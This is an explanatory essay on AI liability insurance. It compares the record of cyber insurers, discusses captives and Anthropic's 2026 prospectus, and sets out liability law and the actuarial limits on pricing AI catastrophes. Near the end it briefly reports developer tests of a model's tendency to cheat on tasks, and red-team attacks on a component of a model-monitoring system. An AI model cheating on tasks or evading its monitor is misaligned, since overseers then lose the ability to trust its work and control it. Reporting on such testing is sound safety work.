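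Insurers can be overconfident too. If several of them bid for a developer's business, the winner is likely to be the one that most underestimates the risk. Trout replies that experienced insurers have learned to charge more when they are uncertain, and that regulators make them prepare for rare disasters. This is a reason to expect insurers to be cautious, but cautious insurers can still fail to foresee a risk. By Trout's own account, insurers had not priced in the attacks of September 11, 2001 or the long COVID-19 lockdowns.

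Risk-based prices could therefore correct for insolvency among small developers, and for overconfidence if the insurer estimates the risk better than the developer does. Correcting the race between developers, the neglect of shared research and the damage to a common reputation also requires an insurer that covers every leading developer or can impose conditions on all of them.

### Whether insurers will do the work

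The leading AI developers are few and large, which makes careful inspection more worthwhile for insurers than it would be if they were selling a thousand small policies. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention, but the specialist AI policies on sale in 2026 have limits well below that.

Small limits encourage insurers to learn from claims rather than study a risk in advance. When a risk is new, they often sell a little cover after only a modest effort to understand it, and they may even charge too little in order to win customers and collect data faster. This is a sensible way to learn about chatbot errors, but an insurer cannot afford to learn about catastrophes from the first claim, so it usually refuses to cover them. Trout reports that insurers had to be pushed into covering nuclear plants and, after 2001, terrorism,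 but that they studied those risks in advance once they had money at stake.

The effect of insurance also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless, and courts often decide this by comparing it with the rest of its industry. An insurer that covers a whole industry could then keep claims down by keeping the usual standard low. Trout warns that such an insurer would help the worst companies catch up but might resist research that raised the standard for everyone. This is a serious problem for the proposal, because the single insurer that would solve the problem of copied research also has the most reason to hold standards down. Trout proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless.

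Harm that takes years to appear is even harder for insurance to discourage. Many workers sued over asbestos decades after breathing it in. By then, a higher premium could not change what their employers had done, and an insured company might have closed. An underwriter may also be tempted to sell cover for such harm too cheaply and leave the claims to a successor.

Trout concludes that insurers will not do enough of this work by default, and proposes a law requiring a few leading developers to buy a large amount of catastrophe cover from an insurer they do not individually own.

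### Premiums tied only to size

Supporters can argue that insurers who can't tell which safeguards work could still charge by size alone, for example by revenue or computing power. Such a premium wouldn't reward safeguards, but it would make risky activity more expensive. Ben-Shahar and Logue compare premiums to a pollution tax, which makes a company count the harm it does to others when it decides how much to produce.

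Suppose three firms like the one with $40 million earn $3 million, $4.5 million and $6 million a year before paying for any harm or precautions. Without insurance, each expects to pay $2 million in damages, so all three stay in business without taking the precaution and together cause $15 million of expected harm. If each must buy full cover at a flat $5 million, only the firm that earns $6 million stays in business, and expected harm falls to $5 million.

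So a crude premium can work, but it is wasteful. With a risk-based premium, each firm could buy both the precaution and the cover for $4 million. The firm that earns $4.5 million would also stay in business, and total expected harm would be lower still, at $4 million. If the firms are solvent and judge their risks correctly, the crude premium is no better than liability alone, because they would buy the precaution without insurance.

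The premium would probably be too small to restrain the largest developers much. Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that catastrophe cover of up to a few hundred million dollars would cost about 6% to 10% of the limit each year. At 10%, the $300 million of cover that OpenAI has reportedly arranged would cost $30 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $5 billion or more that it is estimated to have spent on research and development in 2024.

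Size can also be a poor measure of risk. If premiums were based on revenue, a developer would pay nothing extra for a dangerous model it had not yet released, even if it was already using the model internally. Computing power would be a better measure, but it would not distinguish a well-guarded model from a poorly guarded one of the same size. The American fund that pays for oil spills has a similar weakness, because most of its money comes from a fixed tax on each barrel. Trout argues that such funds do nothing to encourage care and make sense only alongside strict regulation.

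## What cyber insurers did for their customers' security

Cyber insurers have also set premiums largely by size, and their record is the closest test of whether insurance makes fast-changing software safer. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to grow the cyber insurance market. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) says the government hoped insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked, offer discounts to companies that took them, and update their requirements every year, much faster than a regulator could.

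The cyber insurance market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff argue that the insurance does little to make companies' computers more secure. They say it helps companies pay for incidents and avoid liability.

### Why insurers could not tell good security from bad

Insurers began with very little data. American companies had to report thefts of personal information, but usually not ransomware or espionage, and most kept those attacks quiet to avoid lawsuits and embarrassment. Early policies therefore covered little except data breaches. Even after insurers had built up their own claims records, those records were a poor guide to future claims because attackers kept changing tactics. Congress did not pass a broader reporting law until 2022, and it had not taken effect when Schwarcz and Wolff wrote *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025).

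Insurers relied on long questionnaires to judge an applicant's security. A typical form asks whether the company encrypts its data, installs updates regularly and uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company may honestly answer that it uses MFA but have forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts, which an attacker can then use to get in. An insurer may be able to cancel a policy over a false answer, but this answer is true. Adriko and Nurse (2024), in *Does Cyber Insurance Promote Cyber Security Best Practice?*, found that insurers' application forms also asked too little about governance and recovery from attacks.

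A technical inspection would reveal more. But according to Schwarcz and Wolff, brokers and customers press insurers to keep the process undemanding, and an insurer that insists on an inspection may lose the customer to one that doesn't.

Because they could not measure security well, most insurers based premiums on revenue and industry, and gave little or no discount for better security. This was still a reasonable way to stay solvent. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviews 18 studies of what predicts security incidents. In one of them, revenue was the best predictor of a claim. In another, on web-hosting companies, measures of size explained 71% of the variation in abuse of their networks, and adding dozens of security indicators explained only another 3%.

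*Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers have also preferred to limit cover rather than adjust its price. It points out that a company is unlikely to spend $100,000 on security to save $10,000 on a policy with a $100,000 limit.

Insurers also lacked good evidence on which precautions to require. Their claims files often did not record what safeguards a customer had at the time of an attack, and Schwarcz and Wolff partly blame the lawyers that insurers supply. After an attack, a lawyer often directs the technical investigation. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) explains that one reason is to keep the findings confidential. The security company CrowdStrike reported that outside lawyers requested 49% of its investigations, according to Dark Reading's *Breach Response Shift*.

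*Lessons Lost*, by Woods, Böhme and colleagues, found that these lawyers often restrict access to documents and tell investigators not to produce a formal report or write down how to fix the problem. Schneier notes in *How Attorneys Are Harming Cybersecurity Incident Response* that the research included 69 interviews with experts. Trout, who is much more hopeful about insurance, agrees that lawyers do this and says they sometimes keep the findings from the policyholder too. The insurer then pays for an investigation that may not help anyone prevent another attack.

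### The ransomware losses and what insurers demanded afterwards

In 2019 and 2020, claims for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, rose far faster than insurers had expected. Insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Some organisations found it almost impossible to buy cover, according to the broker Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023).

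Insurers also became stricter about whom they would cover. Marsh's specialists identified 12 precautions that applicants should have, including MFA, tested backups, staff training, prompt software updates and software that detects attacks on individual computers. A business that lacked any of them was more likely to be refused, and Marsh McLennan reports that the 12 precautions have since become minimum requirements. Pain and Romanosky cite an airport that Allianz declined to cover, partly because it did not use MFA for remote access.

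Trout attributes the losses to insurers failing to foresee the COVID-19 pandemic rather than failing to understand cyber risk. The loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims, was only 32.4% for cyber insurance in 2017, a year of major attacks. It jumped in 2020 and 2021 and later returned to its earlier level. Trout argues that criminals exploited the sudden move to remote work. That probably made the losses worse, but Marsh McLennan dates the surge in ransomware to 2019, before the pandemic.

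The later fall in the loss ratio is also weak evidence of better security, since higher prices alone could have caused it. Suppose insurers collect $100 million in premiums and pay $70 million in claims, a loss ratio of 70%. If they double their prices and customers suffer the same attacks, the ratio falls to 35%. Trout accepts that healthy overall ratios are little evidence of how accurately insurers price each customer, and that insurers achieved them partly by excluding or capping catastrophic losses.

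### Do the required precautions reduce claims?

Marsh McLennan tested this by matching customers' answers to its security questionnaire with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. The claims include incidents that companies reported to their insurers but that led to no payment. For each precaution, Marsh McLennan divided the chance of a claim among companies without it by the chance among companies with it. A ratio above 1 means that companies with the precaution were less likely to have a claim.

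| Precaution | Chance of a claim without it ÷ chance with it | Companies that said they had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools that enforce secure settings on all systems ("hardening") | 5.58 | 96% |
| Limits on employees' administrator rights | 2.92 | 35% |
| Advanced security software on individual computers | 2.23 | 82% |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within a week | 2.19 | 24% |
| A target of fixing critical flaws within a week | 1.57 | 53% |
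| MFA for remote access, administrators and sensitive data | 1.44 | Not given |

These ratios probably exaggerate the effect of some precautions. Only about 40 in every 1,000 companies lacked hardening, and companies that neglect something so common probably neglect other things too. The figures for fixing flaws also suggest this. A target for fixing critical flaws quickly had a weaker link with claims than a target for less urgent ones, even though critical flaws are the most dangerous. A likely explanation is that only unusually careful companies hurry to fix less urgent flaws. Marsh McLennan considered each precaution separately, so it could not isolate the effect of any one.

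The MFA result is the most revealing, because insurers had made MFA one of their main demands. Companies that required it for administrators had slightly more claims than those that didn't, with a ratio of 0.85. Only companies that used it in all three places had clearly fewer. By contrast, Woods and Seymour cite a Microsoft study in which MFA cut the risk of a break-in to individual accounts by 99%. Microsoft was testing its own product, and large companies may face more skilled attackers, but Woods and Seymour also suspect that companies apply MFA inconsistently. They conclude that how a company implements a precaution, which a yes-or-no questionnaire doesn't capture, matters more than whether it has one.

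Insurers can check some of this by scanning a customer's network over the internet for outdated software and other weaknesses. In Bitsight's *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics* (2022), Marsh McLennan compared outside scans of 365,000 organisations with incidents that its customers reported between 2018 and 2021. Bitsight's overall security score and 13 narrower measures all correlated with incidents. Of the narrower measures, how quickly an organisation fixed known flaws correlated most strongly. Bitsight sells these scores, but it had no access to Marsh McLennan's incident data.

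Insurers' own figures also link customers' security to how often they make claims. Woods and Seymour report that customers of the insurer Coalition were 33% more likely to make a claim if they had one unresolved critical flaw. Those using software that its maker no longer supported were 3.69 times as likely to claim. At another insurer, At-Bay, 0.19% of customers that ran Microsoft's email software on their own servers made a claim, compared with 0.07% of those that used Google's online email service.

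Across the 18 studies, the two most effective measures were reducing the number of ways into a network from outside and fixing flaws quickly. Eleven of the studies came from industry, and Woods and Seymour were both affiliated with Coalition. They argue that commercial bias would have favoured products that companies can sell, not the routine maintenance that the evidence supports. That is a fair point, but researchers who rely on outside scans will tend to find that externally visible weaknesses matter most.

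This evidence shows that insurers can identify customers who are likely to make claims, but not that insurers made those customers safer. To show that, researchers would have to compare insured companies with similar uninsured ones, or customers whose insurer required a precaution with customers whose insurer did not. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial, and most could establish only a correlation.

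Surveys provide more direct evidence. Pain and Romanosky cite one by the security company Sophos, in which 76% of companies said they had spent more on their defences in order to apply for cyber insurance. Sophos sells such defences, and extra spending does not guarantee fewer attacks, but at least some of the money probably helped.

### Did cyber insurers learn in time?

Trout replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that cyber insurers did learn, though late. They now scan customers continuously instead of relying only on an annual questionnaire, and some get information from the cloud companies that host their customers' systems. They have also agreed on precautions every customer should take, such as multi-factor authentication, which Trout takes as proof that lasting safeguards can exist even when technology changes quickly.

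There is some evidence that cyber insurers helped protect their customers in ways that an annual questionnaire could not. In March 2024, for example, insurers warned customers about a flaw in Citrix software and told them how to fix it before ransomware gangs could use it against them.

Pain and Romanosky, writing for an association of insurance companies, say insurers still choose customers mainly by questionnaire, even though outside scores may predict claims better. They rely on a study of policies that one large American broker sold between 2019 and 2022, so they may miss more recent progress. Bitsight says insurers who write more than half of the world's cyber premiums use its data, but this does not show how much the data affect what a customer pays.

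Schwarcz and Wolff seem right about prices but too pessimistic about minimum requirements. An insurer that cannot calculate a fair discount for multi-factor authentication can still refuse to cover a company without it. This probably made many businesses somewhat safer after 2019, though nobody has measured by how much. An insurer could find out fairly easily by choosing at random which customers get extra help with fixing security flaws, then comparing their claims with those of its other customers.

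Insurers did not discover most of these precautions. Marsh McLennan says that experts had considered them essential for years. Insurers pressed companies to adopt them, but only after heavy losses.

### Which lessons apply to AI developers

Several of the same problems are likely to arise with AI. Companies have little reason to publicise harm from their AI systems, and old incidents may be a poor guide to new models. A developer's lawyers would have the same reasons to keep an investigation confidential. A question about whether a developer filters dangerous requests would be as uninformative as one about MFA, because the protection depends on how well the filter works and where the developer has turned it on.

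Schwarcz and Wolff note that attackers cause most cyber incidents, while AI can also do harm by accident, and that accidents should be easier to predict than attackers who adapt. But they expect AI to change too quickly for this to help insurers much outside narrow uses. They also point out that AI losses fall under many kinds of insurance, so insurers have less chance to build expertise in one place.

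AI developers are harder to insure well than cyber customers for other reasons too. Cyber insurers had a list of accepted precautions to enforce, but experts agree on little about AI safety beyond the general value of audits and testing. Cyber insurers could also compare thousands of customers, while there are only a handful of leading AI developers. Finally, ransomware victims suffer much of the damage themselves. Pain and Romanosky report that about 52% of the money spent on cyber claims pays for crisis help, such as investigators and lawyers. It is harder to persuade AI developers to take advice that mainly protects other people.

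Insurers could only partly apply outside scanning to AI developers. Scanning works for networks because the insurer can see the same entry points as an attacker. An insurer could likewise probe a developer's public model for weaknesses, but it could not see how the developer trained the model or test unreleased models. Cyber insurers face a similar limit, since a scan cannot show whether a company monitors its own network. They use a questionnaire to ask about what scans miss, so they still depend largely on what customers tell them about anything inside the company.

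## Why an AI developer would accept an insurer's conditions

After the ransomware losses of 2019 and 2020, cyber insurers could insist on multi-factor authentication because many of their customers needed insurance. An AI developer that doesn't need insurance can reject an insurer's conditions and carry on as before.

Suppose an insurer offers a developer $300 million of cover, but only if the insurer's engineers can test each new model for three weeks before release. The delay would cost the developer $50 million in lost profit, but the cover is worth only $20 million more to it than the premium, so the developer will refuse. For the developer to accept the tests, the insurer would have to improve the offer by at least $30 million, or the developer would have to face some other penalty for going uninsured.

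Without insurance, a developer could face damages it can't afford, customers who refuse to sign contracts, directors who refuse to serve, or penalties for breaking a law that requires insurance.

### The cover the largest developers have

OpenAI reportedly had at most $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report. Accounts of the exact figure conflicted. OpenAI had raised about $60 billion from investors by then, so its cover equalled at most 0.5% of the money it had raised.

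According to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026), the largest AI companies are struggling to buy as much insurance as they want. This gives insurers some leverage, since they could offer a higher coverage limit to a developer that lets them inspect its work. But a developer that has trouble buying insurance also has a reason to do without it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered using investors' money to pay legal claims.

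Anthropic settled with authors for $1.5 billion in 2025, the largest copyright settlement in history according to EconoFact, and Semafor reports that some of the money came from Anthropic's own funds. The case is weak evidence about accidents, because the authors sued over how Anthropic had acquired their books, which model testing could not have prevented. But it shows that a leading developer can take a very large loss with incomplete insurance and keep growing.

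In its prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, Anthropic told investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the harm that AI incidents could cause (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic also said a single insurer, or the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover such harm. Companies include many warnings in prospectuses because investors can sue over omissions, so this one is not an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is. Still, it weakens the case for relying on insurers to supervise developers, since an insurer without expertise can't tell a developer what to fix.

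Anthropic also told investors that delaying a model for more testing could hurt its competitive position. An insurer that demanded extra tests would be asking the company to take the same risk.

Sellers reports that the prospectus also discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit. A company that makes such promises in effect acts as an insurer. Its business partners rely on its wealth, so they have less reason to ask whether it is insured.

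### Self-insurance and captives

A company self-insures when it keeps a risk and pays any losses with its own money, either from a reserve set up for this purpose or from its general funds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds* reports that OpenAI considered a form of self-insurance in 2025.

A captive is a more formal way to do much the same thing. The developer sets up a subsidiary, gets it an insurance licence in a place that welcomes captives, such as Vermont or Bermuda, and gives it some capital. The subsidiary then sells its parent a policy, collects premiums and pays claims.

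Suppose a developer puts $400 million into a captive and pays it a $40 million premium. Later that year, a court orders the developer to pay $150 million to people its model has harmed. The captive pays, leaving it with $290 million instead of $440 million. But the developer owns the captive, so the developer is $150 million poorer, just as if it had paid the victims directly.

Companies still find captives useful. A captive spreads the cost of losses over many years, can cover risks that no other insurer will take, and can buy reinsurance, which is often unavailable to ordinary businesses. It can also bring tax advantages.

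A captive insurer, which is owned by the developer it insures, can't be an independent check on that developer. The developer appoints the captive's board, decides what the policy requires, and can rewrite the policy if a requirement gets in the way of a release. The captive's engineers may be excellent and find serious problems, but they ultimately report to the company they are inspecting.

A developer's captive insurer doesn't create moral hazard, because the developer still bears the whole loss and so has as much reason to be careful as it had without insurance. But the captive gives it no additional reason to be careful, and will probably overlook whatever the developer overlooks or underestimates.

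An outsider can gain some influence if the captive buys reinsurance. If the captive pays the first $400 million of a loss and a reinsurer pays the next $400 million, the reinsurer has money at stake and can ask to inspect the developer. But the reinsurer has the same bargaining problem as any other insurer, because the developer can choose to go without the second $400 million of coverage.

Captives can also be hard to spot. In an arrangement called fronting, an ordinary insurer issues the policy and passes most or all of the risk to the customer's captive. A business that asks a developer for proof of insurance will see a well-known insurer's name, even though the developer is carrying the risk itself.

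### What the flotation changes

Anthropic now needs insurance against ordinary losses much less than it did when it settled the authors' copyright lawsuit. It had raised $32 billion by October 2025, according to Semafor. A year later it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The settlement would take about 1.1% of that money, and a $300 million loss about 0.2%.

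A company this rich saves money on average by carrying small risks itself, because premiums are higher than expected claims. Suppose a $300 million policy costs $30 million a year, in line with the upper end of Trout's estimate, and there is a 5% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. The expected claim is $15 million a year, so the company pays $15 million a year more than it can expect to get back. That may be worthwhile for a firm that a $300 million loss would bankrupt, but Anthropic could easily absorb the loss.

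Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and its market value was about $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. It can't pay victims out of that valuation, and some of the proceeds of the sale went to existing shareholders, but a company with such valuable shares can usually raise more cash after a bad year.

Anthropic might accept quite intrusive conditions in return for cover against a very large loss. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, several times its cash, so an unexpected bill for $50 billion could seriously harm the company. But Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that insurers may not be able to sell such cover.

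Going public gives Anthropic's directors more reason to want insurance for themselves. If the company's value falls by 5% from $1.75 trillion, shareholders lose $87.5 billion, and some may sue if they think its leaders misled them. They have few other remedies. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a single special share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the vote on most matters, so outside shareholders usually can't outvote it.

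Even a rich company can't always pay its directors' damages for them. Anthropic is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law lets a company pay its directors' damages in many lawsuits. It can't do so when shareholders sue the directors on the company's behalf and win, because the company would be paying itself. Insurance can cover the damages in these cases, so a director with savings to protect may refuse to serve without it.

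A very rich developer's strongest need for insurance is probably liability cover for its directors, but Baker and Griffith's research suggests that insurers will make little use of that need to impose conditions. Developers can also avoid outside insurers, because since 2022 Delaware has allowed companies to cover their directors through captives, which are insurers that the companies own.

### Why small vendors have less choice

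A small company that sells AI tools to other businesses is in a much weaker position. Its customers know it could not pay for a serious mistake, so they may ask for proof of insurance before they sign.

A start-up with 20 employees might want to sell a hospital a tool for summarising patients' records. The contract would bring in $2 million a year, but the hospital requires its suppliers to carry $5 million of liability cover. An insurer might offer the policy for $60,000, provided that the start-up logs every summary and pays clinicians to check a sample, which would cost another $200,000. The start-up would probably agree, because without a policy it would lose the whole contract. The insurer, with $5 million at risk, can therefore use the threat of a lost sale to change how the product works.

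CSIS argues that for many American businesses, perhaps most, an activity they can't insure is effectively prohibited. Businesses that use AI say they want cover. In a survey of 600 decision-makers that Jia and colleagues analysed for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, more than 90% believed they needed insurance against AI risks. Saying so in a survey doesn't commit them to buying it, and what they will pay and which conditions they will accept would be better evidence of demand.

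Pressure from customers has limits. A hospital that asks only for a certificate learns that the start-up has a policy, but may not learn what the policy excludes. The start-up then has every reason to buy a cheap policy with few conditions. Customers who care about safety would have to specify what the policy must cover, or insist on an insurer that inspects.

The hospital can't make the same demand of the developer whose model the start-up uses, because even large customers have little bargaining power with the leading developers. The insurer's influence therefore tends to stop at the start-up that built the tool.

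### Insurance does little without liability

A liability insurer pays only what its customer legally owes. If the law rarely makes developers pay for harm, developers have little reason to buy cover, and insurers that sell it have few claims to prevent.

In the earlier example, a $2 million precaution prevented $3 million of expected harm a year, and victims always recovered their losses. If victims win only one case in five instead, the precaution saves the insurer $600,000 in claims, so even an insurer with perfect information would have no financial reason to require it. Victims would have to win more than two-thirds of their cases for the precaution to save the insurer more than it costs.

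People harmed by AI may often lose in court. Under a negligence rule, they have to prove that the developer was careless, and experts disagree about what a careful developer would do. If a criminal used the model, the developer can argue that the criminal is to blame. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, the law professor Gabriel Weil treats such misuse separately from cases where the AI system itself goes wrong, and is most concerned about harm to third parties, who never had a contract with the developer.

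The worst disasters pose a further problem, because no company could pay for them and the victims might not be alive to sue. In episode 28 of AXRP (2024), a podcast on AI safety, Weil discusses a proposal to let people sue AI companies over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic". Courts would award punitive damages as well as compensation, to reflect the greater harm the company had risked.

For example, suppose a certain kind of failure usually causes $100 million of harm, but for every 100 such accidents there is one catastrophe that costs $1 trillion. Nobody will ever collect $1 trillion in damages. If the court instead adds $10 billion to the damages for each smaller accident, 100 accidents will cost developers the missing $1 trillion. A developer that expects to pay those damages has a reason to prevent the catastrophe.

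This could work well as a liability rule, but it may leave insurers with a small role. California and New York are among the states that bar insurers from paying punitive damages. In those states, a developer like Anthropic would have to pay the $10 billion itself, which would put pressure on the developer but give its insurer no extra reason to inspect it. Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to catastrophe, and developers would dispute those estimates.

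A commentary from the legal think tank LawAI argues that liability is well suited to AI because it works even when people disagree about the risks. Lawmakers who want to require a precaution have to agree in advance that the danger is real. Under liability, a company that thinks its product is harmless can go ahead, and it pays only if it turns out to be wrong. This is an advantage, but liability does little to restrain an overconfident developer until the harm has been done.

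*How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes the opposite case. It notes that software has driven much of the country's growth while largely escaping the liability that other American industries face, and warns that lawsuits could halt that growth. Congress and the states have shielded other technologies, including COVID vaccines, from many claims. A similar shield for AI would remove much of developers' reason to buy liability insurance.

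### What the law requires so far

AI developers are already liable for some harm. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* rejects the idea that they are safe from lawsuits until legislators act. In 2025 a jury awarded more than $240 million, most of it in punitive damages, to the victims of a crash involving Tesla's driver-assistance software (mentioned in Tufts Now). But nobody yet knows how often courts will hold the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for what other people do with it.

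In 2024, California's legislature passed a broader bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. The state's attorney general could have sued them if a violation hurt people. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them.

Newsom signed a milder successor, SB 53, in 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It doesn't give victims a new right to damages or require developers to carry insurance. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes, or about $1 million every 16 minutes. The law may still help victims indirectly, because if a developer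 breaks its own published safety plan, their lawyers can use that as evidence of carelessness.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes companies liable for defective software without proof of negligence. Member countries have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law. It could create more demand for insurance than anything California has passed, although victims still have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury.

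AI developers' liability in the United States could also shrink. In *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), an opinion piece for The Capitol Forum, Zephyr Teachout accuses AI companies of asking Congress to override state laws. Most American liability law is state law, so the effect on insurance would depend on whether Congress blocked only new state AI statutes or ordinary lawsuits as well.

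In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls for more regulation (Amodei, 2026). He outlines legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. He does not include liability or insurance among them. Such a law could still increase liability, because American courts often treat a breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. Amodei also reports that Anthropic has voluntarily begun to work with embedded evaluators, which shows that a developer may give outsiders access without pressure from an insurer, though it can presumably withdraw that access too.

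A law could also require developers to buy insurance, as it does drivers, however rich they are. Trout wants such a requirement for leading developers. It would have to exclude captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, or a developer could comply by paying premiums to its own subsidiary. It would also have to specify what happens if no insurer is willing to sell the cover, since developers would otherwise have to stop operating.

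## Missing loss records and reliance on developers' own evaluations

Even if a law required every leading developer to buy insurance, insurers would still have to decide what to charge. To do that, they need to know how often claims occur and what they cost on average, and nobody has reliable figures on either for developers of general-purpose AI models.

### How many claims an insurer needs

Actuaries have a classical standard for deciding when a claims record is large enough to rely on by itself. They want a 90% chance that the number of claims they observe is within 5% of the true average. If claims are independent, a count of n claims typically varies by about √n, or 1/√n as a share of the count. About 90% of outcomes are within 1.645 times that amount, so the insurer needs 1.645/√n to equal 0.05:

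n = (1.645 ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 1,082 claims

An insurer with 20 claims a year would need 54 years to collect that many. After one year, its margin of error would be about 37%.

The standard of 1,082 claims applies only to claim frequency. Claims also differ in size, so an insurer needs more of them to estimate the average cost. If the standard deviation of claim sizes is three times the average, the insurer needs ten times as many claims, or about 10,820.

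Insurers rarely have enough claims on a new product to rely on their own record alone, so they combine it with other evidence. Under one common rule, an insurer gives its own record a weight of √(n/1,082), where n is the number of claims. With 20 claims the weight is 0.136, so most of the estimate comes from other evidence, such as the claims of similar businesses. With no claims the weight is zero. There are hardly any businesses similar to a leading AI developer, so the other evidence comes mostly from the developer.

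A record with no losses gives an insurer only limited evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Suppose a developer's models have been in use for 20 model-years (one model used for one year is one model-year) without a catastrophe. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is p, the chance of seeing none in 20 model-years is (1 − p)²⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%. At 95% confidence, the insurer can therefore rule out only a yearly chance above about 14%. For a $1 billion loss, the expected cost is $140 million a year if the chance is 14% and $10 million if it is 1%, and the record is compatible with both. To rule out anything above 1%, the insurer would need about 300 loss-free model-years.

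The calculation assumes that every model-year carries the same risk. But a new model may have abilities that its predecessors lacked, so their loss record is only partly relevant to it. If the insurer counts each year with an old model as half a year with the new one, its 20 model-years become 10 and the 14% becomes 26%. In a contribution to the report by Jia and colleagues, Tomo Asaka of the insurer Tokio Marine adds that models keep changing, which makes it hard to choose when to underwrite them.

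It also assumes that insurers hear about every loss. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if a criminal uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware, the victim and its insurer may never know that AI played a part. If insurers hear about only half of all losses, the 14% doubles to 28%.

Some AI losses are much easier to count than others. Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may be able to predict crashes of self-driving cars, because crashes are public and fairly frequent. Lawsuits are also public, but their number is rising quickly. CSIS cites figures from the insurance start-up Testudo showing that American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and by 137% in the last year alone. An insurer that based its prices on the previous year's lawsuits would have charged far too little.

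Severity is no easier to estimate. Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement is a single case and gives little indication of what a court would award people injured by a model. Legal costs are also uncertain. *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI*, a guide from the large insurer Chubb, warns that they can rise when a claimant has to prove a defect or negligence and the evidence is unclear.

### What underwriters use instead

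Without claims to count, an underwriter has five main kinds of evidence about a developer.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who chooses what to include | Can an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The developer answers the insurer's questions | The insurer picks the questions, and the developer decides how much to say | Only by inspecting the company |
| System card | The developer, sometimes with outside evaluators | The developer | Partly, if the tests are public and the model is on sale |
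| Safety framework and risk reports | The developer | The developer | Rarely, because the evidence is mostly internal |
| Benchmark scores | Researchers write the test, and the developer or an independent tester runs it | Whoever publishes the scores | Yes, if both the test and the model are available |
| Incident reports | Usually the developer, sometimes a victim or an outside tester | Whoever publishes the report | Rarely, because the developer holds the records |

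The insurer has the most control over the questionnaire. The law penalises false answers, but cyber insurers found that a true answer about multi-factor authentication can still hide a gap in security. An underwriter can ask only about dangers that somebody has already thought of.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fast model, reports tests of its safeguards, its behaviour when working alone, its tendency to cheat on tasks, and how much it could help someone make dangerous weapons. An insurer could hardly have designed all these tests itself.

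A safety framework is a developer's published promise about which dangers it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Under its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. The public version of its April 2026 report on Mythos Preview, a model it restricted to vetted users, leaves out some passages. Anthropic promised to show these passages to some external reviewers and ask them whether the cuts were appropriate. This is sensible, but an insurer that is not one of the reviewers has to price the risk from the public version.

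Anthropic also corrected its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) three days after the report's date. According to the list of changes, the company clarified that its testers had attacked one key component of the system that monitors the model, not the whole system. An underwriter who read the first version might reasonably have trusted the monitoring more than the test justified. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the correction, since no outsider could have found the mistake by repeating the test.

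### Gallagher Re's case against benchmarks

Gallagher Re argued in June 2026 that benchmarks are not fit for underwriting, although they look like the best evidence in the table because they produce numbers and outsiders can often check them. Gallagher Re is a reinsurance broker, so it would gain from a bigger AI insurance market.

Ed Pocock, Gallagher Re's global head of cyber security, argues that benchmarks show what a model can do under controlled conditions, while insurers need to know how and how often models fail, and whether many customers' models could fail together (quoted in Rosanes, 2026, *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*).

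Suppose two pharmacies each use a chatbot that answers a million questions a year, and both chatbots run on models that score 98% on a medical benchmark. Even if that score carries over to real questions, each chatbot gives 20,000 wrong answers a year. If one wrong answer in 10,000 leads to a claim, the insurer should expect two claims a year, but if one in 1,000 does, it should expect 20. One model might make harmless mistakes about opening hours while the other gets doses wrong, even though both have the same benchmark score.

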